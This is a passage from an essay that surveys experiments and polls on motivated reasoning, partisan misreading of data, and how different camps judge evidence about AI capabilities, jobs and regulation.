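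The best test of the claim about skill did not support it, but did support the claim about misreading. The 9.3-point gap is much smaller than either of Kahan's, perhaps partly because his figures describe people some distance from the political centre. The gap shrank only to about 8 points when the researchers controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the policy, which had a separate effect of 6 points. This partly separates motives from priors, but a survey question measures a prior only roughly, and whatever it misses can still show up as an effect of politics.

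Political divisions don't always lead people to misread data, either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. These subjects bitterly divided Americans, yet Democrats and Republicans read the tables almost equally well.

One recent study suggests that skill, or at least schooling, sometimes does go with more bias. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a news quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. The science questions also covered public health and some conspiracy theories. People who scored higher on an intelligence test did better, even when the right answer contradicted their views, and overall they were no more or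 less biased than others. On the science questions, however, more educated people let their opinions sway their answers more. People with more cognitive ability also held stronger opinions on those questions, which could explain the result without skill itself increasing bias, because people with strong opinions have more reason to defend them.

Cefala and his colleagues suspect that harder material leaves more room for bias, since they found more bias with their difficult quiz than earlier studies had found with easier questions. *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) adds a little support. It found that people's conclusions about politically charged numbers leaned towards their ideology, but significantly less so when the researchers simplified the problem.

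### Separating the motive from the prior

People who read a table about gun control already have beliefs about guns. To show that a wish is distorting how someone reads the data, researchers need to either find evidence that those beliefs can't explain or create the wish themselves. Three experiments do this in different ways.

Thaler asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime, refugees and climate change. They answered each with the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message that the true answer was above or below that number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to judge which.

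Suppose someone thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 40, and then gets a message that it is above 40. A source that is always right would send this message if the answer is above 40, and a source that is always wrong would send it if the answer is below 40. The person considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An unbiased reader should therefore learn nothing about the source, however strong their beliefs about the subject.

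The 9-point preference for messages that suited people's party was therefore hard to explain by their prior beliefs. It appeared on eight of the nine political questions and again in a preregistered repeat a year later. Participants trusted messages on neutral subjects less than congenial political messages but more than uncongenial ones, so they were trusting the congenial messages too much and the uncongenial ones too little. On political questions, they also trusted false messages more than true ones. Their first guesses tended to err in their party's direction, and when they did, any message that placed the answer even further in that direction was false. Many participants then revised their guesses, usually away from the average person's view, so the messages increased disagreement even though they contained no information about the source.

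The puzzle is artificial, and someone who gave the first number carelessly could reasonably learn something from the message. Thaler checked for this and found it unlikely to explain the results. Earlier experiments used informative messages to test whether people responded more to good news than to bad. Thaler lists three that found they did and five that didn't. He thinks people's general reluctance to change their minds outweighed the bias in many of them, which is a good reason to use messages that shouldn't change anyone's beliefs.

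Tyler Hubeny and colleagues created group loyalties instead of relying on existing ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave over 600 Americans a sham personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, telling them that the test had determined the placement. Participants then judged whether statements were true, such as one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

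The researchers assigned people to teams at random, so members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain on average than members of Team Greece. Each team still accepted statements that flattered its own country more readily. The researchers separated two possible explanations: how well people could tell true statements from false ones, and how much convincing they needed before accepting any statement. Loyalty affected how much convincing they needed, which was less for flattering claims and more for unflattering ones.

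This is the clearest evidence in this section that group membership alone can bias judgment, but it is little help in estimating how large the bias is. Someone who doesn't know how many Nobel laureates Greece has produced may as well guess in their team's favour, and nobody loses friends or income over a wrong answer. Real partisans have more at stake and usually know more about the subject.

In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton (2024) studied how 2,000 Americans responded to facts on nine issues, including climate change, taxes and policing. Participants first guessed a fact, such as how many of the past 20 years were among the hottest on record according to NASA. Some then learned that the true figure was 19 and gave their opinion on climate policy. Others, without learning the true figure, said what their opinion would be if it were 19. Their answers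 provided a standard for judging how the informed group responded. A control group gave an opinion without hearing any figure.

People who imagined being told a fact said it would noticeably change their opinions, but those who were actually told it gave much the same opinions as the control group. The gap between predicted and actual change was largest for facts that didn't suit the person's politics. Bias explains this better than a simple failure to predict one's own reactions, which should occur with welcome facts too.

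The comparison may exaggerate the problem, though. People in the hypothetical group considered three different values of each fact in turn, which strongly hinted that their opinion should depend on it. Saying they would change their minds was also easy and made them look open-minded. The experiment establishes that people show less open-mindedness than they claim.

Lilley and Wheaton later gave the hypothetical group the real figure. People mostly responded as they had said they would. But on a closely related question, where they had made no such commitment, they were almost as biased as everyone else, and a week later much of the bias had returned even on the first question. On this evidence, a reader who writes down in advance how a benchmark result would affect their view of a model's reasoning might be no fairer about what the result means for jobs.

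### When opposing evidence persuades

Experiments that measure opinions directly have mostly found that people shift towards evidence that contradicts their views. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They tested whether people would move away from the evidence, a reaction they called backlash. For the death penalty, they adapted the design of Lord, Ross and Lepper but randomly varied which way the evidence pointed, to measure the effect of each kind. They found no backlash. Supporters and opponents generally moved in the same direction, towards whatever evidence they had read.

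This is consistent with Thaler and Stagnaro, because people can discount evidence and still move towards it. Suppose a report is right 70% of the time, and two readers both start at 50%. One takes the report at face value and moves to 70%. The other dislikes its conclusion, treats it as right only 61% of the time and moves to 61%. Both moved in the right direction, so an experiment that measures only direction will miss the bias. And if two opposed groups each move 5 points the same way, they still disagree as much as before.

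Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, tried to find out why people resist evidence in some studies and are persuaded by it in others. In the first of two experiments, 1,514 Americans read either an unrelated article or one about whether the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, had slowed or sped up the growth of health costs. Some articles used strong national evidence, and others used weaker evidence, such as small differences or local figures.

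Democrats and Republicans both moved towards what they had read, even when it was unwelcome. The gap between the parties' attitudes to the law narrowed by about 4 percentage points on average. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence, but it didn't make them more biased. It should have if people use weakness as an excuse to reject evidence they dislike. Kim questioned many of the participants again after 80 and 160 days and found that they had forgotten welcome and unwelcome information equally.

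The second experiment, with 4,506 people, added partisan hostility. Before reading, some partisans wrote about why their own party dissatisfied them, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. Some of the articles also contained insults, such as calling the Trump administration "irresponsible and despicable", but presented the same evidence.

Without the hostile writing task or the insults, uncongenial articles moved people's attitudes about 6 points towards the evidence, and congenial ones about 4. With either or both, uncongenial articles moved them about 3 points and congenial ones about 7. Under these hostile conditions, the same evidence pushed Democrats and Republicans about 5 points further apart on average. The clearest case was a polite article in favour of the law, which moved Republicans by 6 points if they had been criticising their own party,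 but not at all if they had been criticising the Democrats.

Kim assigned people to these conditions at random, so the groups had the same beliefs, values and prior knowledge on average, and these can't explain why one group listened and the other didn't. The writing task is better evidence than the insults because it left the article and its author unchanged. A writer who calls opponents idiots gives readers a sound reason to doubt the writer's fairness, so an unbiased reader might discount the article too. Participants in the first experiment responded in much the same way without a writing task, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on people being unusually open to persuasion after listing their own party's faults. Both experiments used paid online volunteers, and the second did not check whether the divergence lasted.

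*The Fairest Test*, an essay by a political scientist who trained with leading advocates of motivated reasoning, reports a similar result. The essay's author and Patrick Liu asked each person what they cared about and had a language model write an argument against their view on it. They did this because critics of the persuasion experiments could say that most participants didn't care enough about the topic to defend their views. Mild counterarguments left people less certain, while vicious ones made their views more extreme.

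### What survives

The experiments suggest that people do favour evidence that fits their views, but usually only modestly. Stagnaro's and Thaler's 9-point figures measure different things, but neither is nearly large enough to suggest that people are immune to facts. Strict belief polarization seems to require another factor, and hostility is the best-supported candidate.

Both sides show this bias. A 2022 study by Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston found "little evidence" that conservatives are more prone to it than liberals, as quoted in a report by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues that re-examined the study. Thaler also found no sizeable differences between demographic groups after accounting for party preference.

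The claim that skill with numbers generally makes people more partisan readers should be dropped, at least until someone reproduces it in a sample as good as Stagnaro's. This matters for arguments about AI because the most vocal people in every camp are highly numerate, and Kahan's result made it tempting for outsiders to dismiss them all as clever people defending a side. The later evidence doesn't justify that, but it doesn't show that experts are impartial either. In Stagnaro's study, numerate people read the tables more accurately but still favored their own side about as much as everyone else did.

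The effect of hostility may be the more useful warning. An AI sceptic who reads about a new capability result in a post mocking sceptics is in roughly the same position as Kim's Republicans after they had listed what they disliked about Democrats. So is a worried forecaster who reads about a flaw in METR's graph in a post about doomsday cults. Either might have accepted the same point from a less hostile source. Still, Kahan and his colleagues stress that very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. A result about guns or health insurance applies to AI only as far as people have come to treat beliefs about AI as signs of group loyalty.

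## Experiments on how people read evidence about AI

Researchers have run far fewer of these experiments on AI than on guns or health insurance, and the participants have mostly been students or the general public rather than members of the AI camps. The experiment most similar to Kahan's with gun-control tables comes from Germany. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether people misread a table of results when the right answer clashes with their feelings about AI.

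### German tables comparing AI with people

The first of their two preregistered studies had 1,692 participants. They read that researchers had asked people how satisfied they were with the handling of their applications for a resident's parking permit. One version of the table had these figures, without the last column:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
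|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants had to say which method applicants rated better. The correct answer was AI, although the raw counts favored the clerks, a mismatch also found in Kahan's tables. In a second version, the researchers swapped the figures so that the clerks did better. Two more versions used the same numbers to compare "Municipality A" with "Municipality B". Participants had no reason to favor either municipality, so mistakes on those tables should come only from difficulty with the arithmetic.

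The second study, with 2,464 people, used higher-stakes topics. One table compared self-driving and conventional cars by how many test drives had involved a dangerous technical failure, using the numbers from Kahan's skin-cream problem. Another showed how often psychiatric experts and an AI program had been right when they predicted that a prisoner considered for early release would not reoffend. The researchers dropped a fourth topic, AI that detects tumours, because they had mixed up the labels in two of the tables.

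Before showing participants a table, Hemesath and Tepe gave them a standard questionnaire about AI, covering, for example, whether it is useful, exciting, sinister or prone to error. They also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly.

On the neutral parking tables, people's attitudes to AI made no difference. On the tables that mentioned AI, people whose attitudes best fitted the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw the neutral version, and those whose attitudes clashed with it most were more than 20 points less likely. This was true of both people who liked AI and people who disliked it, and the pattern for self-driving cars was similar. These figures describe people at the ends of the attitude scale, so the typical effect must be smaller, and the figures aren't directly comparable with the 9-point average that Stagnaro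 and his colleagues found for American politics.

In the results for prisoners, people did worse than the neutral group when the right answer clashed with their attitudes, but no better when it matched those attitudes. Perhaps some people who like AI in general are uneasy about a program that helps decide who leaves prison, and so did not want the evidence to favor it.

Views on regulation had much less effect. They made no significant difference to how people read the parking tables, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about the slight effect for cars. They clearly mattered only for the prisoner tables, where they made people up to 15 points less likely to find an unwelcome answer. Poor measurement may partly explain this. Answers to the regulation questions hardly correlated with each other, so the researchers relied on one question. Using a different one produced a considerably stronger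 effect for the prisoner tables.

Another possible explanation is that supporters of AI regulation fall into two camps. Some think AI is too unreliable to trust, while others think it will soon be too powerful to control. Only the first camp has reason to resent a table showing that AI outperforms a clerk.

### Whether expectations could explain the German results

The neutral tables rule out bad arithmetic as the explanation, but they don't show whether the cause is what people want or what they expect. The questionnaire mixed the two, since someone can agree that AI makes errors without wanting it to fail.

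Expectations would matter most to people who couldn't work out the answer. In the parking study, only 52% of participants chose correctly, about what chance would produce. Suppose that 40% of people are guessing. On a neutral table, half of them will be right by luck, which adds 20 points to the group's score. On a table about AI, guessers who think well of AI will pick AI. They add 40 points if AI is the right answer and none if the clerks are, so their group scores 20 points higher or lower than a group given the neutral table. This is roughly what happened, and it could happen even if no one wanted a particular answer to be right. The wording may have encouraged it, because the question began by asking people who they "think performs better".

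Guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the partisan gap in Stagnaro's study remained after adjustment for prior beliefs. Hemesath and Tepe measured general attitudes but did not measure whether people had expected the clerks or the AI to do better, so nobody can make the same adjustment to their data.

They do discuss a related possibility, that readers distrust the source of a table that contradicts what they know. To test this, they suggest varying the stated source of the figures, such as an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. That would show how much of the effect comes from distrust, but not how many people had guessed, which would require asking for their expectations first.

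The study shows that people's attitudes to AI can change their answer to an arithmetic problem, even in a country where AI has not been much of a party issue. It does not show how much of the change comes from what they want to be true.

### Marking an essay by a machine

Much of the evidence about AI is work that people must judge for themselves. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked students in Shenzhen, China, to rate the logic of two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking. Both came from drafts of one student's paper. He produced the first draft with Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, and wrote the second himself. The AI passage was clearly organised but contained little reasoning, and it cited research that did not exist. The human passage was lively and full of familiar examples,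 but opinionated and poorly argued.

Students were not told which passage was written by AI, but about nine in ten of the 129 in the first part guessed correctly. Just over half rated the human passage higher, and about a quarter preferred the AI one. Those who preferred the AI passage praised its clear logic and its evidence, not realising that the evidence was invented. Those who preferred the human passage said that the AI one lacked reasoning and seemed to offer smooth writing in place of sound argument.

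In the second part, Cun and colleagues gave a new group the same task plus 23 questions about AI writing. Among the 204 students they analysed, opinions of AI's logic best predicted how the two scores compared, while opinions of its style and creativity had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that students had judged the passage by what they already believed about AI.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion well. The students answered the questions about AI after rating the passages. A student who had just read a badly reasoned passage and recognised it as AI's work had a good reason to say that AI reasons badly. So the passages may have shaped the students' opinions of AI, rather than the other way round. The passages also had different strengths, so two fair readers could rank them differently.

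The paper's table of averages also contradicts its text. As labelled, the table shows that students who preferred the AI passage had a lower opinion of AI's logic, while the text claims the opposite. This may be a labelling mistake. The statement about ethics approval and preregistration names two British universities, where none of the authors work, and refers to a "writer study" that the paper doesn't contain. The statement seems to belong to other research, so readers can't rely on the claim of preregistration.

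Changing only the label is a better test, because then everyone judges the same work. Millet, Buehler and colleagues did this with art in four experiments with 1,708 people (*Defending humankind*, 2023). Participants liked the same artwork less, and found it less creative and less awe-inspiring, when it was labelled as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) similarly found that people were generally less willing to join an organised public discussion if AI would help to run it, but this reluctance disappeared among those who saw AI as beneficial.

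These experiments show that the label affects people's judgments, some more than others. They are weaker evidence that people misjudge what AI can do, because someone may reasonably think that creativity depends partly on how an artist made a picture, which makes the label relevant. The label has no bearing on whether a proof is correct or a program works.

### Whether people move the goalposts

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by deciding that a skill was never important as soon as a machine acquires it. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed something similar when the program AlphaGo began beating the world's best players at the board game Go: people who talked about it seemed defensive and turned quickly to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the pair tested the idea.

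Researchers listed 20 human traits, ten that AI seemed to share, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. The 200 people they surveyed largely agreed with this division. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human.

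People who had read about AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to human nature than people who had read about trees did. Merely telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect. The researchers had also predicted that people would rate the traits humans share with AI as less essential, but participants did not. Santoro said people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature".

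That failed prediction matters more to the AI debate than the successful one. Sceptics are accused of moving the goalposts by saying that chess, mathematics or passing the bar exam never required real intelligence. After reading about AI, people in this experiment put more value on love and humour, but they didn't rate logic as less important, which would have been the nearest equivalent. Valuing humour more isn't a mistake about AI, because no fact settles how essential humour is to being human. Reading about a machine that can reason may remind people of what else they care about.

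Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. The experiment was also about human nature in general, and someone who cares deeply about how intelligence is defined might respond differently.

### An explanation without a motive

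People can also misjudge AI because they judge it as they would a person. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux call this "human projection". Their 2025 paper, *Human Learning about AI*, starts from the sensible way people estimate each other's ability. Suppose a strong mathematics student gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 90% and 20%. A correct answer to a hard question is then three times as likely from the strong student, but a correct answer to an easy question is only 1.1 times as likely. A mistake on an easy question is ten times as likely from the weak student, but a mistake on a hard question is only twice as likely. Correct answers to hard questions and mistakes on easy ones are therefore the most informative results.

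This works only if the same questions are hard for everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people estimate how hard a task is for AI by taking a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, people correctly judge what is hard for the AI, and at 1 they assume that exactly the same things are hard for it as for humans.

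Researchers gave 414 school mathematics questions to people and to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%. Some questions were much harder than others for people, but ChatGPT missed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, a pattern no human test-taker showed. The difficulty of a question for people therefore barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right.

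The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's performance earned money for accuracy. They gave it about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the questions easiest for humans and 65% on the hardest. The researchers then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one question and asked them to predict how it would do on another. The researchers estimated that seeing it succeed on the hardest questions raised predictions by about 13 points more than seeing it succeed on the easiest, and that seeing it fail on the easiest lowered them by about 5 points more than seeing it fail on the hardest.

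Dreyfuss and Raux found the same kind of reaction outside the laboratory, with a real chatbot called Dewey that answers parents' questions. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but it sometimes answered the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on installing the seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but a person might make the first mistake. The researchers showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real failures of one kind or the other, chosen so that other parents had rated them equally useless. The stranger mistakes reduced trust in the chatbot considerably more, and 39% of people who had seen them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more understandable mistakes.

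This could explain a common kind of disagreement about AI without assuming that either side wants it to fail or succeed. A sceptic posts that a chatbot can't count the r's in "strawberry", and an enthusiast posts that it has solved a problem few mathematicians could. Each has picked the kind of result that would be most informative about a person.

Projection can't explain everything, though. If two people saw the same results and both judged AI as if it were human, their views should move in the same direction. Projection can drive them apart only if they see different results or start from different beliefs, and motives can still influence what people choose to read and repeat. Projection also doesn't explain the responses to the parking tables, which showed readers exactly how well the AI had done.

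Human difficulty can sometimes be a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. METR's time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too. The mathematics experiment used an old model and short multiple-choice questions, so it can't establish how misleading human difficulty is for current models. It suggests that human difficulty may be a better guide for some kinds of tasks than for others, so readers should have a reason for assuming that it is or isn't reliable.

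An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both how hard a task is for humans and how welcome the result is. If people are projecting, both camps should read too much into an AI's failure at a task that humans find easy. If their motives shape their reading, people who hope that AI will fail should read more into that failure than people who hope that it will succeed.

### Predictions and arguments instead of results

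Some experiments have tested how much claims about AI persuade people. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. A control group received no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reproduces the abstract of their journal article, 2,440 people took part and the nearer dates generally made them no more worried about losing jobs. The nearer dates also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three predictions raised concern about unemployment but didn't measurably change policy preferences.

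UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the most distant forecast date, 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't measure how credible people found each date. If so, their reaction was reasonable, since a short text claiming that machines will take over most jobs within two years may be better evidence of its author's views than of what AI will do. People who carry on as before after hearing an alarming forecast aren't necessarily in denial.

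Arguments from the other side sometimes have more effect than arguments people already agree with. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who started out positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one, so the two sides moved closer together.

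That is the opposite of what identity-protective cognition would predict. One explanation is that people have usually heard the arguments for their own view before, so the opposing statement contains more that is new to them. The statements also did not come from a real politician or party, so they lacked the hostility that divided readers in Kim's experiment. Most of the public had probably not yet joined a camp, since fewer than a quarter of the control group knew that language models work by prediction.

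A small study at Harvard examined people who cared more about the subject. Nate Soares spoke there in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers, before and after the event, to a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from broad ranges. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

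Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The two groups had started with similar estimates. This is roughly what we would expect if people followed Bayes' rule, since experts would already have taken familiar arguments into account. But the experts may also have just been stubborn, and ten people are too few to say much about either explanation.

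The study had no control group, so it can't show what caused the change. People may have found the arguments sound, or they may have given the answer they thought was expected after an hour with a persuasive speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only about half of them answered both surveys. One of the two authors was also the speaker. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, but that only compares the pattern they saw with one in which people were equally likely to move up or down. The ratio is good evidence that estimates in the room rose, but not that the arguments justified the rise. An audience that heard an equally able sceptic would have been a useful comparison.

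### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown real results from the most advanced AI systems to people from opposing AI camps and measured how each camp's views changed. The participants in the studies above were mainly members of the public, students and parents. Hemesath and Tepe used invented figures, and the AI that Dreyfuss and Raux tested was out of date by the time their paper appeared. An experiment by Anelli and others, described by Battiston and colleagues, came closer by showing workers videos of language models doing the task most central to their jobs. The videos changed the workers' support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but the experiment looked at occupations and policy preferences, not at whether rival camps drew different conclusions about what the models could do.

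*Anticipating AI*, a registered trial on how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning, may add relevant evidence. It was due to finish in September 2026, but its public registration omits the design so that participants can't find out what the trial is testing.

Without such an experiment, anyone who says that loyalty makes sceptics or worried forecasters misread capability evidence is extrapolating from studies of other people, and often of other topics. The experiment would be awkward to run because people in the camps read new results within hours and soon know what their allies think of them. Researchers who showed them a published graph would mostly measure opinions they had already formed. To avoid this, an AI company or an evaluator such as METR would have to share a result with the researchers before announcing it, giving them time to record what each camp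 expected and how it reacted.

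## Surveys of parties, experts and AI company staff

Pollsters have asked the public about AI far more often than psychologists have run experiments on the subject. In their surveys, how closely beliefs about AI follow party lines depends on whether the question is about what AI can do, whether it is good, or what the government should do about it. Someone can think that AI is powerful and harmful but that the government should not regulate it. Most polls that compare the parties cover harm and government policy, and few cover what AI can do.

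### Concern about AI

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean towards either party. Concern had fallen by 9 points among Republicans since 2023. Among Democrats it had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

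The national figure stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2025, even as the parties moved in opposite directions. It was 52% again in June 2026, when *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) broke the answers down by age. Concern among adults under 30 had risen from 31% in 2021 to 55%.

### Trust in government and companies

Party affiliation affects answers more when a question names an institution. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026, when Donald Trump was.

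| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Each party trusted the government more when its own side was in charge. A new administration brings new policies, and voters who dislike them have a reason to expect worse regulation, so this shift isn't necessarily bias. Anderson and Bishop found a similar pattern with foreign regulators. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States.

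OpenAI's reputation has also become more partisan. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known brands, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, Axios reports. In 2024 the difference was 1 point. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only 1 point, although it angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two companies sell similar products, so if the parties' views of the technology explained OpenAI's gap, Anthropic should have a similar one. OpenAI's gap probably has more to do with the company's politics, or with what people believe its politics are.

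Distrust of AI companies could still affect how people read evidence about capabilities, because much of that evidence comes from the companies. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI has a reason to treat its benchmark scores as weaker evidence of capability than a Republican would. No poll described here tested whether people do this.

### Regulation, medicine and jobs

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March 2026, then questioned most of them again in June and July. The party figures below come from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

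| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on medical research | 57% | 57% | Feb–March |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US overall | 36% | 41% | June–July |
| AI will have a negative effect on the economy | 30% | 45% | Feb–March |
| AI will have a negative effect on jobs | 50% | 66% | June–July |
| AI will have a negative effect on the environment | 37% | 58% | June–July |
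| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | June–July |

Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats said the government had regulated AI too little, though the shares differed by 22 points. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said it had regulated AI too much, so enthusiasts who want fewer rules have little support among either party's voters. Answering "too little" is also partly a criticism of the current administration, which Democrats have other reasons to criticise.

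The parties agreed about medicine and differed most about the environment and jobs, which they already disagreed about before AI. The 5-point gap between them on AI's overall effect is small enough to be chance. Opinions varied far more with how often people used AI. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected a negative overall effect, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

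Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues examined economic expectations more closely in the 2026 study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. According to Dolan, they asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They sorted respondents into four groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers rather than by traits such as age or income. The most favourable group expected AI to assist workers and bring lower prices and better products, and tended to support retraining and education. The most threatened group expected companies to replace workers to save money, and preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, including bans on some systems.

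The study links these beliefs to party, which fits Annenberg's figures on jobs and the economy, but Dolan gives no percentages by party, so his account doesn't show how strong the link is. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), however, job loss was the most common fear in every state, Republican or Democratic.

None of these questions is directly about what AI can do. If people who expect AI to replace workers think it can do their work, Democrats might rate its abilities more highly than Republicans do. But people can also expect employers to replace good workers with bad software, as several writers on the left predict.

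### Whether the left dismisses AI

Dan Kagan-Kans argues in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that left-wing intellectuals have refused to take AI seriously. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all of which describe chatbots as machines that predict or rearrange text without understanding it. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans compares these critics to conservatives who argued that carbon dioxide was too scarce to matter, at only 0.04% of the atmosphere, and overlooked how it absorbs infrared radiation. He argues that people who dismiss AI because "it only predicts the next word" similarly overlook what a system must learn in order to predict well.

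Kagan-Kans traces the idea largely to Emily Bender, who has argued that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn its meaning. In Bayesian terms, this assigns a prior of zero to the claim that a language model understands anything, and no evidence can raise that prior. Bender is entitled to define understanding this way, but her definition doesn't determine whether a model can write a working program. Kagan-Kans's best point is that many people who repeat the idea think they are describing what AI can do.

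Some of them have made testable predictions. In autumn 2025 n+1 wrote that the technology's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Three much stronger models came out within weeks, and progress has not stalled since.

Kagan-Kans is less convincing when he accuses the left of contradicting itself by saying both that AI doesn't work and that people will lose their jobs to it. Doctorow claims that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI". That may be wrong, but it is coherent, since managers sometimes buy things that don't work.

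Part of his explanation does not depend on motivated reasoning. Researchers who expected rapid progress tended to move to industry, where the computing power was, which left universities with more of the sceptics. Academic publishing is also too slow to keep up with new models. People on the left tend to trust universities more than companies, so they hear mostly from the sceptics. If that is right, they still trust the same sources they always have, but those sources have become less representative.

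Catherine Bracy of the campaign group TechEquity replied from the left in *The Critics are Right*. She mostly agreed with Kagan-Kans, and wrote that anyone working on AI policy on the left has to admit that the dismissive view is widespread. Her statement carries some weight because she was describing her own colleagues. But she thought both sides cared too much about whether the view is correct, since AI is already changing society either way. Her group leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations whose campaigns in California assume that AI will have profound effects. She also recommended a rebuttal by the technology writer Brian Merchant, which she said makes a strong case that the left already leads on the issue. She thought the left's larger failure is that it talks about corporate power and governance while the right talks about children, relationships and what it means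 to be human.

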